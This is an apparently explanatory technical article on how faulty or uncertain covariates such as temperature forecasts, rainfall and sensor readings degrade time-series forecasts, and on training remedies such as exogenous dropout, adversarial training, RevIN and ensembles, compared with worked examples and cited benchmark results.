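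With a constant offset, the demand error cannot exceed $b/(1-a)$, here 10 MW. *SLiDE* derives a similar limit for a different error, caused by simplifying how covariates act on a model's internal state. No such limit exists when $a$ is 1. For example, a reservoir keeps nearly all its water from one hour to the next, so a constant error in the predicted inflow grows to 24 times the hourly error after a day, while independent errors typically total only 4.9 times the hourly error.

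A constant offset does the most harm only because $a$ is positive. With $a = -0.9$, successive effects have opposite signs, and the 1 °C offset causes an error of only 0.5 MW after 24 hours. Errors that alternate between too warm and too cold then do the most harm.

A nonlinear model's sensitivity to its previous prediction changes from step to step. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), a study of cement plants, writes the total error of a recursive forecast as a sum of one-step errors, each multiplied by the sensitivities at all later steps. Temperature errors accumulate in the same way, except that each is also multiplied by the model's sensitivity to temperature in the hour the error occurs.

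### Errors that grow with lead time

When the temperature error grows, the demand error can grow faster. In the last row of the table, the temperature error doubles between 12 and 24 hours, from 0.5 to 1 °C, while the demand error nearly triples because the earlier errors still affect it.

Researchers who design building controls often model weather forecast errors as a first-order autoregression. *Quantifying and simulating the weather forecast uncertainty for advanced building control* (2025) fitted this model to temperature and solar forecasts for four cities and found that the simulated errors had nearly the same distribution as the real ones. *The Power of Diversity* (2016) gives one reason such errors persist. A building may be some distance from the weather station, so the temperature at the building can differ from the forecast in the same direction for hours.

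*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) lists settings for low and high levels of temperature error. At the low level, the first error has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. Each later error is 0.92 times the previous one plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, so the errors' standard deviation rises to about 1.0 °C after 24 steps. If each step is an hour, the demand model above turns these errors into a demand error of 7.1 MW after a day. Independent errors with the same spread in each hour would cause a demand error of only 2.3 MW.

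At the high level, the temperature error grows from 1.5 to 2.2 °C, and the demand error reaches 16 MW, compared with 4.9 MW for independent errors. This setting also includes a bias, which adds an average error of about 4 MW.

The utility can use such a model to calculate a range for its demand forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025), which applies the same kind of error model to room temperatures, notes that a linear combination of these errors is normally distributed if the fresh noise is. But the model's settings have to fit the weather service and the variable. Danner and de Meer found that irradiance errors grew little from the first forecast day to the second, whereas *Predicting Forecast Error for the HRRR Using LSTM Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the weather model's error rises steadily with lead time.

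### A direct forecaster uses the same wrong temperatures

*A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework* recommends predicting all steps jointly because this avoids feedback and so limits the growth of errors. That argument applies to the model's own mistakes, but not to errors in the covariates. In the example, demand $h$ hours ahead is

$$y_{T+h} = a^h y_T + b\left(x_{T+h} + a\,x_{T+h-1} + \dots + a^{h-1}x_{T+1}\right) + \text{noise}$$

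A direct linear forecaster that receives the whole temperature path, as in the comparison by Somalwar and colleagues, learns exactly these coefficients if it is trained on enough accurate data. Wrong temperatures then cause the same errors as in the recursive forecast, 2.3 or 9.2 MW after 24 hours. The errors accumulate because demand itself depends on earlier temperatures, for instance through heat stored in buildings.

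The two designs differ when the fitted model is imperfect. If the recursive model has estimated $a$ as 0.92, the constant 1 °C offset causes an error of 10.8 MW after 24 hours instead of 9.2 MW. A direct forecaster can also learn different weights for each lead time. If it trains on archived weather forecasts whose errors resemble sensor noise, it can give less weight to tomorrow evening's temperature than to the next hour's. A recursive model with a single $b$ gives each temperature the same weight at the step that uses it.

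A direct forecaster may also receive only the temperature for the hour it predicts. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. The forecaster for 24 hours ahead then learns a slope of about 5 MW per degree, because the slope also captures the effects of earlier temperatures, which are correlated with that one. A 1 °C error therefore causes an error of about 5 MW, whether it is independent or part of a constant offset. This is more than a forecaster using the whole temperature path would suffer from independent errors, but less than it would suffer from an offset. The missing temperatures for the other hours add an error of more than 20 MW, even when the one temperature the forecaster receives is exact.

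In the solar simulations by Chen and colleagues, too, error persistence hardly affected LightGBM, which received only the target hour's weather. But the accuracy of GRU and PatchTST, which received all 24 hours, fell markedly as persistence approached 0.9. Using a single hour reduces accuracy less in solar forecasting than in demand forecasting because a panel's output responds to sunlight almost immediately.

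### Errors that enter through the history

A past covariate is known only up to the present, so a recursive model that uses one has to predict it as well. Suppose the utility has a temperature sensor but no weather forecast, and its model predicts temperature by shrinking the latest deviation from the average by a tenth each hour. If the latest reading is 1 °C too high, the predicted temperature $h$ hours ahead is $0.9^h$ °C too high, and the demand error is $h \times 0.9^h$ MW, which peaks at about 3.5 MW after nine or ten hours. A 1 °C error in a single hour of a weather forecast causes a demand error of at most 1 MW.

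A direct forecaster trained on accurate data learns the same overall response to the latest reading, so the faulty sensor affects it just as much. But it has the advantage of not needing a separate temperature model, which could add its own errors.

Some forecasting software requires future values even for covariates measured by a sensor. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* included measured and forecast temperature as separate covariates in its Munich heat-demand test. The foundation model TabPFN-TS needed future values for both, so the test used the same weather forecast for each, and any error in that forecast entered the model twice.

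A single bad reading can also affect many forecasts, because it stays in the input window until the window moves past it. With a window of 168 hours, one faulty hour enters seven successive midnight forecasts. How much harm it does depends on how the model uses the window. Suppose the demand model uses the average temperature of the previous 24 hours instead of the current temperature, and the latest reading is 24 °C too high. The average is then 1 °C too high for the next 24 hours, just like a constant offset, and the demand error grows to 9.2 MW. If the bad reading instead affected only the first hour's temperature input, the error would start at 24 MW but fall to 2.1 MW by the 24th hour.

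Shorter input windows drop bad readings sooner but can reduce accuracy. *C-STRIDE* (Tong, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that maps flood depth across a river basin near Chicago from six stream gauges, terrain and rainfall. With clean gauge data, its error one hour ahead was 18.7% of water depth with one hour of history, 11.4% with 12 hours and 8.6% with 24.

Faults in the target's own sensor enter the forecast through the past values it uses as inputs. If the last demand reading is 50 MW too high, the error in the example shrinks by a tenth per hour and is still 4 MW after a day. Many demand models also use the value from the same hour on the previous day. With a weight of 0.8 on that value, a false 50 MW spike at 6 pm today adds 40 MW to the forecast for 6 pm tomorrow. A recursive forecast then uses its own wrong value as an input, which adds 32 MW at 6 pm the day after.

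Leaving out recent target readings avoids this but loses useful information. *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations* (Nearing, Klotz and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of giving a river-flow model the latest flow measurements. Feeding the measurements in as inputs was more accurate than using them to correct the model's internal state, but it was sensitive to missing data.

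Readings from a working sensor can still cause forecast errors. Tong and colleagues trained their network on simulated gauge records, then gave it real ones from a flood in April 2013. Its one-hour-ahead forecasts were closer to the measured water levels at three of the six gauges than with simulated inputs. At another gauge, it predicted the peak 11 hours early, compared with one hour early before. Feedback can't explain that error, since each forecast covered only one step. Tong and colleagues point to systematic differences between the real and simulated records, such as errors in converting gauge readings to water depth.

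### Training with a noisy force

Few experiments vary both covariate error and forecasting strategy. *SLiDE* comes close because it tests step-by-step and direct models on the same noisy inputs. One of its tasks is the Bouc-Wen system, a simulated vibrating structure whose response depends on both the current force and its earlier motion. The force is the only covariate, and the models forecast 144 steps from 288 steps of history.

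The experiment added random noise with half the force's standard deviation to the future values only, and retrained every model on these noisy inputs. The table shows the mean absolute error on one version of the task, in standardised units. Koopman-Subnet and CT-Subnet come from system identification, which fits models to the recorded inputs and outputs of a physical system.

| Model | Forecast method | Accurate force | Noisy force | Ratio |
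|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman-Subnet | step by step | 0.064 | 0.250 | 3.9 |
| CT-Subnet | step by step | 0.070 | 0.262 | 3.7 |
| SLiDE | step by step | 0.085 | 0.243 | 2.9 |
| TSMixer | all steps at once | 0.092 | 0.286 | 3.1 |
| TiDE | all steps at once | 0.143 | 0.281 | 2.0 |
| TimeXer | all steps at once | 0.160 | 0.284 | 1.8 |

The three step-by-step models carry forward an internal state rather than the predicted target, so an error in the force affects that state and all later predictions. The two system-identification models had the largest relative increases in error, partly because their errors on clean inputs were so small. In absolute terms, TSMixer's error rose slightly more than either of theirs. With the noisy force, the step-by-step models in the table still had lower errors than the direct ones, though by a smaller relative margin. This is some evidence that covariate noise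 doesn't automatically make direct forecasting the better choice, but the models differ in many other ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of the forecasting strategy.

Because the models are retrained, the results show how well each one can learn when its future inputs are always noisy. Like the noise-trained forecaster in the linear example, a retrained model can rely less on the force and more on the clean history. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy a model trained on an accurate force would lose if its input became noisy.

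Noise during training can even improve a model. In a second version of the task, the models trained on one pattern of force and then forecast the response to another. Koopman-Subnet's error fell from 0.721 when the force was accurate to 0.463 when it was noisy, probably because the noise kept the model from fitting details of the training pattern that didn't carry over. If retraining on noisy inputs improves generalisation in this way, it can mask some of the harm the noise does.

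Accuracy fell much less on electricity prices, where SLiDE's mean absolute error rose by 2% to 5% across five markets. The covariates were already day-ahead forecasts of demand and generation, so even the supposedly clean test included realistic errors.

Persistent errors could change the Bouc-Wen results, and a force error that oscillates at the structure's natural frequency, about once every 21 time steps, would probably do more harm than a constant offset. It would keep pushing in time with the motion, so its effect would build up.

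### Rivers and floods

Tests of learned river models have usually varied the covariates or the length of the rollout, without comparing recursive and direct forecasts. In *Accelerating HEC-RAS*, Holmberg, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate a river simulator used by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The networks ran on their own predictions for a year (8,725 hourly steps), with a median error in water level of 0.31 feet (9 cm). But at every step they also received the true flow at the upstream end of the river section and the true water level at the downstream end, which Holmberg and colleagues say greatly reduces drift. In a real forecast, both inputs would be predictions, so the result shows that the feedback was stable but not how accurate the networks would be with wrong covariates.

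*AIFL* (2026) tested a global model of daily river flow with weather forecasts made one to ten days ahead. Accuracy fell with lead time, almost entirely because the predicted flow became less correlated with the measured flow. The average and variability of the predictions stayed about right. The developers had fine-tuned the model on weather forecasts, which taught it to correct for their tendency to predict too much rain at the peaks. This may have removed much of the bias that would otherwise have accumulated, leaving mostly errors in the timing and location of rain.

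Tong and colleagues tested both rainfall errors and feedback in their flood model, but did not compare it with a direct version. One network predicts the six gauge readings an hour ahead and takes its predictions back as input, and a second turns the readings and rainfall into a depth map. After 12 hours, all the gauge readings in the input window are predictions. They ran 40 forecasts of 24 hours on four simulated floods, first with the true future rainfall and then with added noise that grew in proportion to lead time. They did not retrain the model on the noisy rainfall.

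| Future rainfall | Error in water depth after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| True rainfall | 14.5% |
| Noisy rainfall | 14.7% |
| None (model without rainfall inputs) | 38.7% |

The noise is less substantial than it looks, because Tong and colleagues added it independently to each hour and each of the 507 cells of the rainfall grid. The average error in a rainfall value was about a third of the average rainfall, but the error in the average over all cells is only about a 23rd of the error in a single cell, and much of the remainder cancels from hour to hour. The largest errors also came last, when they had little time to affect the river. The test does include a small bias, which apparently did little harm to the forecasts. Rainfall can't be negative, so Tong and colleagues cut off negative values, which made the noisy rainfall about 9% too high on average.

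Real rainfall forecasts misplace storms, mistime them, miss them or predict storms that never come. Tong and colleagues list these errors and call for tests with archived rainfall forecasts. When a forecast wrongly places a storm outside the basin, rain is missing from many cells for several hours, so averaging over the grid would do little to reduce the error.

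## Training forecasters to tolerate bad covariates

Covariate errors often go undetected. A drifting thermometer still gives plausible temperatures, and a weather forecast that will turn out wrong looks like any other. Even if the software can't detect bad values, the utility can train its forecaster so that they do less harm.

### Deleting covariates at random

Exogenous dropout, the remedy that Hu and Ai propose, changes only the inputs used in training. Each training step works as follows:

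1. With probability $p$, and independently for each covariate, replace the whole series with zeros, including its future values.
2. Multiply the covariates that remain by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the average input the same.
3. Train on the altered inputs as usual.

After training, the forecaster runs on unaltered inputs. Hu and Ai standardise all series first, so zero is each covariate's average value. They use $p = 0.3$ in most tests.

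The linear example from earlier shows what this does to a model. Demand rises by 2 MW per degree, temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C, and an estimate from past demand has a correlation of 0.9 with the temperature. Dropout replaces the temperature $x$ with either 0 or $x/0.7$. The difference from $x$ averages zero and has a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\sigma_x^2 = 10.7$$

For a least-squares fit, this is equivalent to sensor noise of about 3.3 °C. The fitted model therefore moves 69% of the weight from the temperature to the history. The table shows the extra squared error in MW².

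| Forecaster | Intact temperature | Noise of 5 °C | Temperature missing (set to its average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained with dropout | 9.1 | 18.6 | 26.6 |
| History only | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The model trained with dropout loses some accuracy when the sensor works, but avoids most of the added error when the sensor fails. It still does worse than the history-only model when the temperature is missing, because a linear model has to use the same weights whether or not the temperature is available. A neural network can do better by learning that a long run of exact zeros means the covariate is missing, and then relying entirely on the history.

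### Electricity prices, a reservoir and a weather station

Hu and Ai tested dropout on three kinds of data: hourly electricity prices in five markets, the daily water level of the Chilean reservoir, and ten-minute readings from a weather station in Jena, Germany, with 20 covariates. The networks received 168 time steps of history and forecast the next 24. The tests corrupted all covariates, past and future, in one of three ways, and left the target's history intact:

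- *Noise* has the same standard deviation as the covariate.
- A *time shift* moves the covariates by a random 3 to 24 steps.
- *Missing* sets every covariate to zero.

The next table shows the MSE of the network DAG as a percentage above or below the history-only floor, averaged over five random seeds.

| Data | Training | Intact | Noise | Time shift | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | without dropout | −27.5 | +32.2 | +24.8 | +23.7 |
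| Electricity prices | with dropout | −26.1 | +3.4 | −7.9 | −4.3 |
| Reservoir | without dropout | −19.7 | −13.4 | −15.4 | −8.4 |
| Reservoir | with dropout | −21.5 | −16.8 | −18.4 | −11.2 |
| Weather station | without dropout | −43.8 | −10.3 | −19.3 | −14.5 |
| Weather station | with dropout | −39.2 | −12.3 | −12.8 | −15.3 |

On electricity prices, dropout raised DAG's error with clean covariates by about 2% and lowered its error under each fault by 22% to 26%. Given these results, dropout lowers the average error if the covariates are faulty more than about 5% of the time.

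The case for dropout is much weaker on the other two datasets, where DAG without dropout was already better than the floor under every fault. On the weather station, dropout raised the error on clean inputs by 8% and made the forecasts worse under time shifts. The station takes a reading every ten minutes, so a shift of 24 steps is four hours, and the shifted covariates probably still contained useful information that the network had learned to use less. Under noise, dropout would lower the average error only if the noise was present at least about 70% of the time.

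Training with dropout also reduced the other networks' errors under noise on electricity prices, but they stayed well above the floor. TimeXer went from 34.3% above it to 25.1%, and iTransformer from 61.9% to 31.4%. iTransformer was above the floor even with intact covariates, so a utility would have no reason to use it. Under noise, DAG averaged 3.4% above the floor, but it was below the floor in the Nordic and German markets and up to 8.5% above it in the other three.

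The floor comes from a different network, PatchTST. When every covariate is missing, DAG can use only the target's history, yet with dropout its error was still 4% to 15% below the floor. DAG therefore seems to use the history better than PatchTST does, so a history-only version of DAG would be a stricter baseline.

The faults in the missing-data test closely resemble those in training. With two covariates, a dropout rate of 0.3 removes both in 9% of training steps. With the weather station's 20 covariates, dropout almost never removes all of them. One of the other networks still went from 38.8% above the floor to 3.5% below it on that dataset, so the benefit doesn't depend on training with the exact fault. But the test only covers software that fills gaps with the average. If the software repeats the last reading instead, the network receives a plausible constant, which never occurred in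 training. The benchmark includes neither this fault nor a constant offset.

For the reservoir and the weather station, the networks received the recorded future values of the covariates, as in a perfect-forecast test. Hu and Ai consider this conservative because it makes the intact covariates as useful as possible. It also makes the clean results on those two datasets better than could be expected in real use. The price data are more realistic, since their covariates include demand and generation forecasts that are available in advance.

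### Choosing the dropout rate

The best value of $p$ depends on how often the covariates fail. The table shows Hu and Ai's results for DAG on electricity prices, again as percentages above or below the floor.

| Dropout rate $p$ | Intact | Noise | Time shift | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27.5 | +32.2 | +24.8 | +23.7 |
| 0.1 | −27.5 | +17.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 |
| 0.3 | −26.1 | +3.4 | −7.9 | −4.3 |
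| 0.5 | −24.2 | −2.8 | −12.6 | −8.8 |
| 0.7 | −21.9 | −6.2 | −13.9 | −10.4 |

A rate of 0.1 did not measurably increase error on clean covariates, and it removed nearly half of the error added by noise. If noise is the only fault, a rate of 0.3 has a lower average error than 0.1 when noise is present more than about 9% of the time. A rate of 0.5 becomes better than 0.3 at about 23%, and 0.7 becomes better than 0.5 at about 40%.

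These thresholds are specific to the price data. On the weather station data, raising the rate to 0.7 increased DAG's error on clean data by more than a fifth, and DAG performed best under noise at 0.3. A utility would have to repeat the sweep on its own validation data, with faults like the ones it expects.

### A gate that stayed open

Dropout doesn't limit how far a bad covariate can move the forecast. Hu and Ai built a second network, BoundEx, to test whether such a limit is necessary. It first turns the target's history into a list of numbers, $h$. From the covariates, it calculates a list of multipliers $a$, a list of offsets $c$ and a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, and combines them:

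$$h_{\text{out}} = (1-g)\,h + g\,(a \odot h + c)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With $g = 0$, the covariates have no effect, and with $g = 1$ they have their full effect. The gate was meant to close when the covariates failed, leaving a forecast based on the history.

The last layer of the network is linear, with a weight matrix $W$, and its output is rescaled by a factor $s$ that depends only on the target's history. If $\hat{y}_0$ is the forecast with the gate closed, then

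$$\lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_0 \rVert \le g\, s\, \lVert W \rVert\; \lVert (a \odot h + c) - h \rVert$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch its input. The possible effect of the covariates is thus proportional to $g$. It still has no fixed upper limit, since a corrupted covariate can make $a$ and $c$ arbitrarily large. Even a closed gate might not give a forecast as good as the history-only floor, because the network learned $h$ while the gate was open.

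In practice, the gate closed only slightly when covariates were noisy or missing. On electricity prices, with dropout in training, it averaged 0.73 with intact covariates, 0.66 with noise and 0.60 with every covariate missing. At 0.60, the bound allows the covariates' path 60% of its full effect. A penalty on open gates made little difference. One likely reason is that the gate doesn't need to close when all covariates are zero, because the multipliers and offsets are then constants, which training can make harmless. Hu and Ai found that dropout pushed the multipliers towards 1 and the offsets towards 0, so the covariates had less influence even through an open gate.

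The formula contains another safeguard, the term $(1-g)\,h$, which always passes part of the history straight through. Hu and Ai trained BoundEx with and without this fallback path. The table shows the results under noise as percentages above or below the floor.

| Data | Neither | Dropout only | Fallback path only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | +81.2 | +25.8 | +28.9 | +11.3 |
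| Reservoir | +165.7 | +116.0 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| Weather station | +68.7 | +38.4 | +26.4 | −0.8 |

The fallback path helped more than dropout on the reservoir and the weather station, and about as much on electricity prices. But the reservoir result overstates the fallback path's value as protection against faults, because the network without it performed badly even with intact covariates, with an error 44% above the floor.

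With dropout, DAG had a lower error than BoundEx on all three kinds of data under every fault. These results support Hu and Ai's conclusion that a network doesn't need a built-in limit to tolerate bad covariates, but they don't show that a limit is useless. DAG and BoundEx differ in many other ways, and DAG was also far more accurate with intact covariates. Adding a fallback path to DAG would be a better test.

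### Masking single readings

A related method deletes individual readings instead of whole series. *FTimeXer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts hourly emissions at three US sites one hour ahead, from 12 hours of history. During training, it sets each covariate reading to zero with probability $p$, without rescaling the others. It also adds a *consistency loss*, the squared difference between the forecasts from the original and the masked covariates. Reducing this loss makes the forecast less sensitive to missing readings.

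Masking 30% of the readings lowered the MSE by 5% to 13%, depending on the site, and the consistency loss lowered it by another 2% to 3%. Masking 50% lost most of the benefit. The data had only a training and a test period, so the best rate of 30% was chosen using the test errors and probably looks slightly better than it would on new data.

Li and colleagues didn't add faults to their test data, so their study doesn't replicate Hu and Ai's result. It shows that masking can improve accuracy on ordinary data, but not that it protects against a failed covariate. Masking can also reduce overfitting, which would lower the error even if every reading in the test data were correct.

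The two methods also prepare a network for different faults. If one hourly temperature is missing, the hours before and after it give a good estimate, so a network trained on such gaps can learn to fill them from neighbouring readings while still depending heavily on temperature. To learn to forecast without temperature, it must sometimes be trained with the whole series missing.

### Noise and archived forecasts

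Adding random noise to the covariates in training has a similar weakness. Suppose the average of 24 hourly temperature readings used in the earlier forecast has a standard deviation of about 5 °C. If independent noise with the same standard deviation is added to each reading, it largely cancels in the average, and training lowers the slope only from 2 to 1.92 MW per degree. If the thermometer later reads 5 °C too high all day, the extra squared error is 92 MW² for the model trained with noise and 100 MW² for one trained on clean data.

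Dropout at a rate of 0.3 lowers the slope to 1.4, because a dropped series is wrong in every hour and its errors don't cancel across hours. The same offset then adds 58 MW² of squared error, part of which comes from the model responding too weakly to real temperature changes. Noise that persists from hour to hour would have a similar effect. Training noise should therefore be as large and as persistent as the expected errors.

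For future covariates, an archive of weather forecasts supplies errors with the right size and persistence. The forecaster trains on the forecasts that were available at the time, paired with the demand that followed. How much this helps depends on the kind of forecast. A linear model gains almost nothing if the forecasts are already calibrated. It can gain more if they are the raw output of a single weather simulation, which has a correlation of only $\rho$ with the actual temperature. Training on the archive then leaves an extra error of

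$$(1-\rho^2)\,\beta^2\sigma_x^2$$

With the numbers above and a correlation of 0.95, this is 9.75 MW², compared with 10 for a clean-trained model, so training on archived forecasts barely helps. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 75 and 100. Training on archived forecasts therefore matters more at long lead times, where a direct forecaster can learn a smaller slope. It also removes bias in the weather forecasts, as long as the bias stays constant.

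Archives of weather forecasts are often too short to train a large network. A compromise is to train first on many years of actual weather and then briefly on the archived forecasts. The river-flow model AIFL was trained this way.

### Training on the most harmful errors

*Adversarial training* looks for the input errors that would hurt the forecast most and trains on those. The version in SensorFault-Bench, projected gradient descent, repeats these steps:

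1. Calculate how the forecast error changes with each input value.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, but never further than $\varepsilon$ from the original.
3. Repeat the first two steps several times.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the error on the altered input.

The network is thus trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2\right]$$

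where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th input value. For a linear forecaster with weights $b_i$ and an original error $e$, the maximum is

$$\Big(|e| + \varepsilon\sum_i|b_i|\Big)^2$$

so the method penalises the total size of the weights. In the example with 24 hourly readings, the most harmful error is a constant offset. Adversarial training therefore prepares this forecaster for an ordinary sensor fault that independent noise hardly covers.

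Searching for the worst errors makes training several times slower, because each round of the search needs its own gradient calculation. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the forecaster also relies too little on accurate readings.

*Randomized training* takes less computation because it adds random changes to the inputs instead of searching for harmful ones. It is a form of noise training. *Fault augmentation* adds simulated sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues trained on seven types of fault that don't appear in their tests, to see whether the benefit carries over to other faults. The seven types include gradual drift, readings scaled up to twice their size, clipped peaks and short bursts of lost readings. A company that knows how its sensors fail could train on those faults directly, and would probably gain more.

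### Rescaling each window

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) changes the network itself. It rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of the current window, as many networks do, and then reverses the rescaling on the forecast. If demand has risen by 200 MW since the training period, the network still receives inputs on a familiar scale, and its forecast starts from the new level.

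RevIN cannot distinguish a real change in demand from a meter error. If the meter reads 200 MW too high, RevIN removes the error from the network's input and then adds all of it back to the forecast. A stuck meter also changes the standard deviation. Suppose demand averages 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and the meter freezes at 1,150 MW for 80 of the 96 hours in the window. The window's average becomes about 1,125 MW and its standard deviation about 69 MW. If the network predicts an ordinary day, the final forecast is 125 MW too high and its daily swings are about a third too small.

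An offset in a covariate does not cause this harm, because the rescaling removes it permanently. The harm comes mainly from faults in the target's history.

### The remedies compared

Windmann and colleagues trained five networks with and without each remedy and tested them all on the eight faults of SensorFault-Bench. They also included *ensembles*, which combine the forecasts of several fitted models. The table shows the change in MSE on clean data, then under the model's worst fault. Each figure is an average over the networks and the median of three training runs. Negative numbers are improvements. For comparison, most of the networks' clean errors lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

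| Remedy | Beijing pollution | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.002, −0.052 | −0.005, −0.026 | −0.005, −0.005 | −0.020, −0.016 |
| Randomized training | +0.025, −0.030 | +0.002, −0.016 | +0.009, +0.008 | −0.004, −0.001 |
| Fault augmentation | +0.005, −0.007 | 0.000, −0.008 | +0.003, +0.002 | −0.010, −0.026 |
| RevIN | +0.006, +0.025 | −0.001, +0.037 | −0.045, +0.010 | −0.063, +0.077 |
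| Ensemble | −0.010, −0.009 | −0.002, −0.016 | −0.005, −0.007 | −0.017, −0.037 |

**Noise and offsets.** On the Beijing and turbine data, where faults in the recorded values did the most damage, adversarial training helped most and barely reduced accuracy on clean data. Randomized training also helped, but it raised the clean error on the Beijing data. Its success against noise is less surprising because it trains on similar errors.

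The networks that improved most were often those that had been most sensitive to bad covariates. On the Beijing data, adversarial training cut the linear model's error under its worst fault from about 0.54 to 0.43. GRU's error was 0.35 without any remedy, and adversarial training didn't improve it. Switching from the linear model to GRU would therefore have reduced the error more than retraining the linear model.

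On Traffic, where missing data and stuck sensors did the most damage, fault augmentation lowered the average error under faults in two of the three runs. The gain was most consistent for PatchTST, whose error fell by 6% to 14%. The training faults include bursts of lost readings filled with the last valid value, which resemble the missing data in the test. In two of the runs, PatchTST with fault augmentation had a lower error under faults than ModernTCN without a remedy, and it remained much more accurate on clean data. Missing data and stuck sensors were also the worst faults on ETTh1, but fault augmentation made almost no difference there.

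Adversarial training raised the degradation ratio on Traffic in all three runs, but it lowered the error under faults in two of them. The ratio rose in those two because the error on clean inputs fell by a larger percentage.

RevIN shows the same conflict on a larger scale. It lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic, probably because the typical level of those series changes over time. But it raised both the ratio and the error under the worst fault on every dataset, in every run. The lower clean error contributed to the higher ratios but can't explain the higher error under faults. Windmann and colleagues suggest that persistent faults distort the averages and standard deviations that RevIN uses, although their tests don't isolate this cause.

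RevIN can still be a reasonable choice for those two datasets. By the figures in the table, it lowers the average error unless the worst fault is present more than about 45% of the time on Traffic or about 80% on ETTh1. When Windmann and colleagues made mild faults more common in the test, RevIN's error under the worst fault was no longer higher than that of the unmodified networks on either dataset.

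Ensembles lowered the error on clean data for all four datasets in every run, and usually lowered the error under faults as well. They can also offset an unlucky training run. In the run where PatchTST became very sensitive to spikes on the Beijing data, an ensemble lowered its error under the worst fault from 1.15 to 0.46. But in another run, the ensemble raised PatchTST's error under faults by 0.17, so ensembles don't reliably protect against faults.

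Randomized smoothing, which averages a trained model's forecasts over several noisy copies of the input, barely changed the average errors. A training loss that gives less weight to large errors increased forecast error for both clean and faulty inputs on three of the four datasets.

No remedy was best on every dataset, so the choice depends on which faults a utility expects. The comparison also doesn't show whether adversarial training or exogenous dropout works better against bad covariates, because SensorFault-Bench doesn't include exogenous dropout and many of its tests corrupt the target's history along with the covariates.

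A remedy's settings can matter as much as the remedy itself. In the main comparison, Windmann and colleagues chose all settings by the error on clean validation data. They then chose the remedies' settings again using corrupted validation data, and a different version was selected in 18 of 28 searches. With the new settings, fault augmentation reduced the degradation ratio on Traffic by 0.065 instead of 0.025, and randomized training reduced it on the turbine data by 0.081 instead of 0.036. The clean errors hardly changed. But the unmodified networks kept their original settings, so some of this improvement may come from the better selection rather than the remedies.

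## Working with inputs known to be missing or uncertain

Some input problems can be detected at forecast time. Software can record that a weather feed is missing, and when a weather service issues many forecasts for the same day, their spread indicates how uncertain they are. A forecasting model can use this information instead of having to tolerate undetected errors.

### River flow from three weather products

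In *How to deal with missing input data*, Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that estimate daily river flow in 531 US basins. Each estimate uses a year of daily weather and 26 fixed properties of the basin. Three weather products, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, each provide their own values for precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. An ordinary LSTM can't run with a gap in its input, so one missing day would prevent it from estimating flow for the next year.

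Gauch and colleagues compared three designs that can run with gaps. They differ in how they prepare each day's weather for the LSTM.

**Zeros and flags.** This design replaces every missing value with zero and adds one flag per product to mark whether that product is missing. A small network then condenses the 15 weather values and three flags into a shorter list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and passes it to the LSTM.

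**Masked mean.** Each product has its own small network, which turns its five values into an embedding. All the embeddings have the same length, so the model can average those of the products that arrived. If $A_t$ is the set of products available on day $t$ and $e_{k,t}$ is the embedding of product $k$, the LSTM receives

$$\bar{e}_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{k\in A_t} e_{k,t}$$

**Attention** also averages the embeddings, but can weight them unequally. Another network computes a list of numbers, the *query*, from the basin's properties, the day's position in the input and the availability flags. The more similar a product's embedding is to the query, the more weight it gets. The masked mean is the special case in which all weights are equal.

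The designs respond differently to a gap. Suppose the three products report 9, 10 and 11 mm of rain, and the third one fails. Averaging the other two gives 9.5 mm. Replacing the third value with zero lowers the average to 6.3 mm, so the network has to learn to scale up the other two whenever the flag is set.

### Gaps, lost products and regional products

In the first experiment, each product was missing on each day with a fixed probability, from 0% to 60%, in both training and testing. At 60%, all three products were missing on about 22% of days. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the squared error with the variance of the flow, fell at about the same rate for all designs. On a second score, which combines correlation, variability and bias, the masked mean was significantly better than zeros and flags at every gap rate except 20%. Attention was generally the worst of the three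 designs, except at the highest gap rates.

The second experiment removed one or two products for the entire input sequence. Gauch and colleagues compared each design with models trained only on the products that remained. When a single product remained, these dedicated models were usually slightly better than the masked mean and attention. Zeros and flags tended to do worst. An operator with three products would need seven dedicated models to cover every combination, so one model that accepts gaps is much easier to maintain.

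In the third experiment, NLDAS was available only in 51 basins around the Ohio, Cumberland and Tennessee rivers. In those basins, all three designs did better than a model trained on all 531 basins without NLDAS. But none did better than a model trained on just the 51 basins with all three products, so training on the other 480 basins brought no benefit here.

The masked mean tended to perform best across the experiments, by a small margin. Attention can reproduce the masked mean by weighting the three products equally, and in all but a few basins its weights stayed close to one third. Equal weights are a good choice when the products are equally accurate, as these three roughly are. If three products had independent errors with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 4 mm, equal weights would give an error variance of 2.7 mm², and the best weights would lower it to 1.8 mm². Attention might therefore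 do better with products of more varied quality, which Gauch and colleagues suggest testing.

According to Gauch and colleagues, Google's flood forecasting system uses four weather products from four providers and combines them with a masked mean. Their test used historical weather records, so it measures the effect of missing weather data but not of errors in weather forecasts.

### Filling gaps before forecasting

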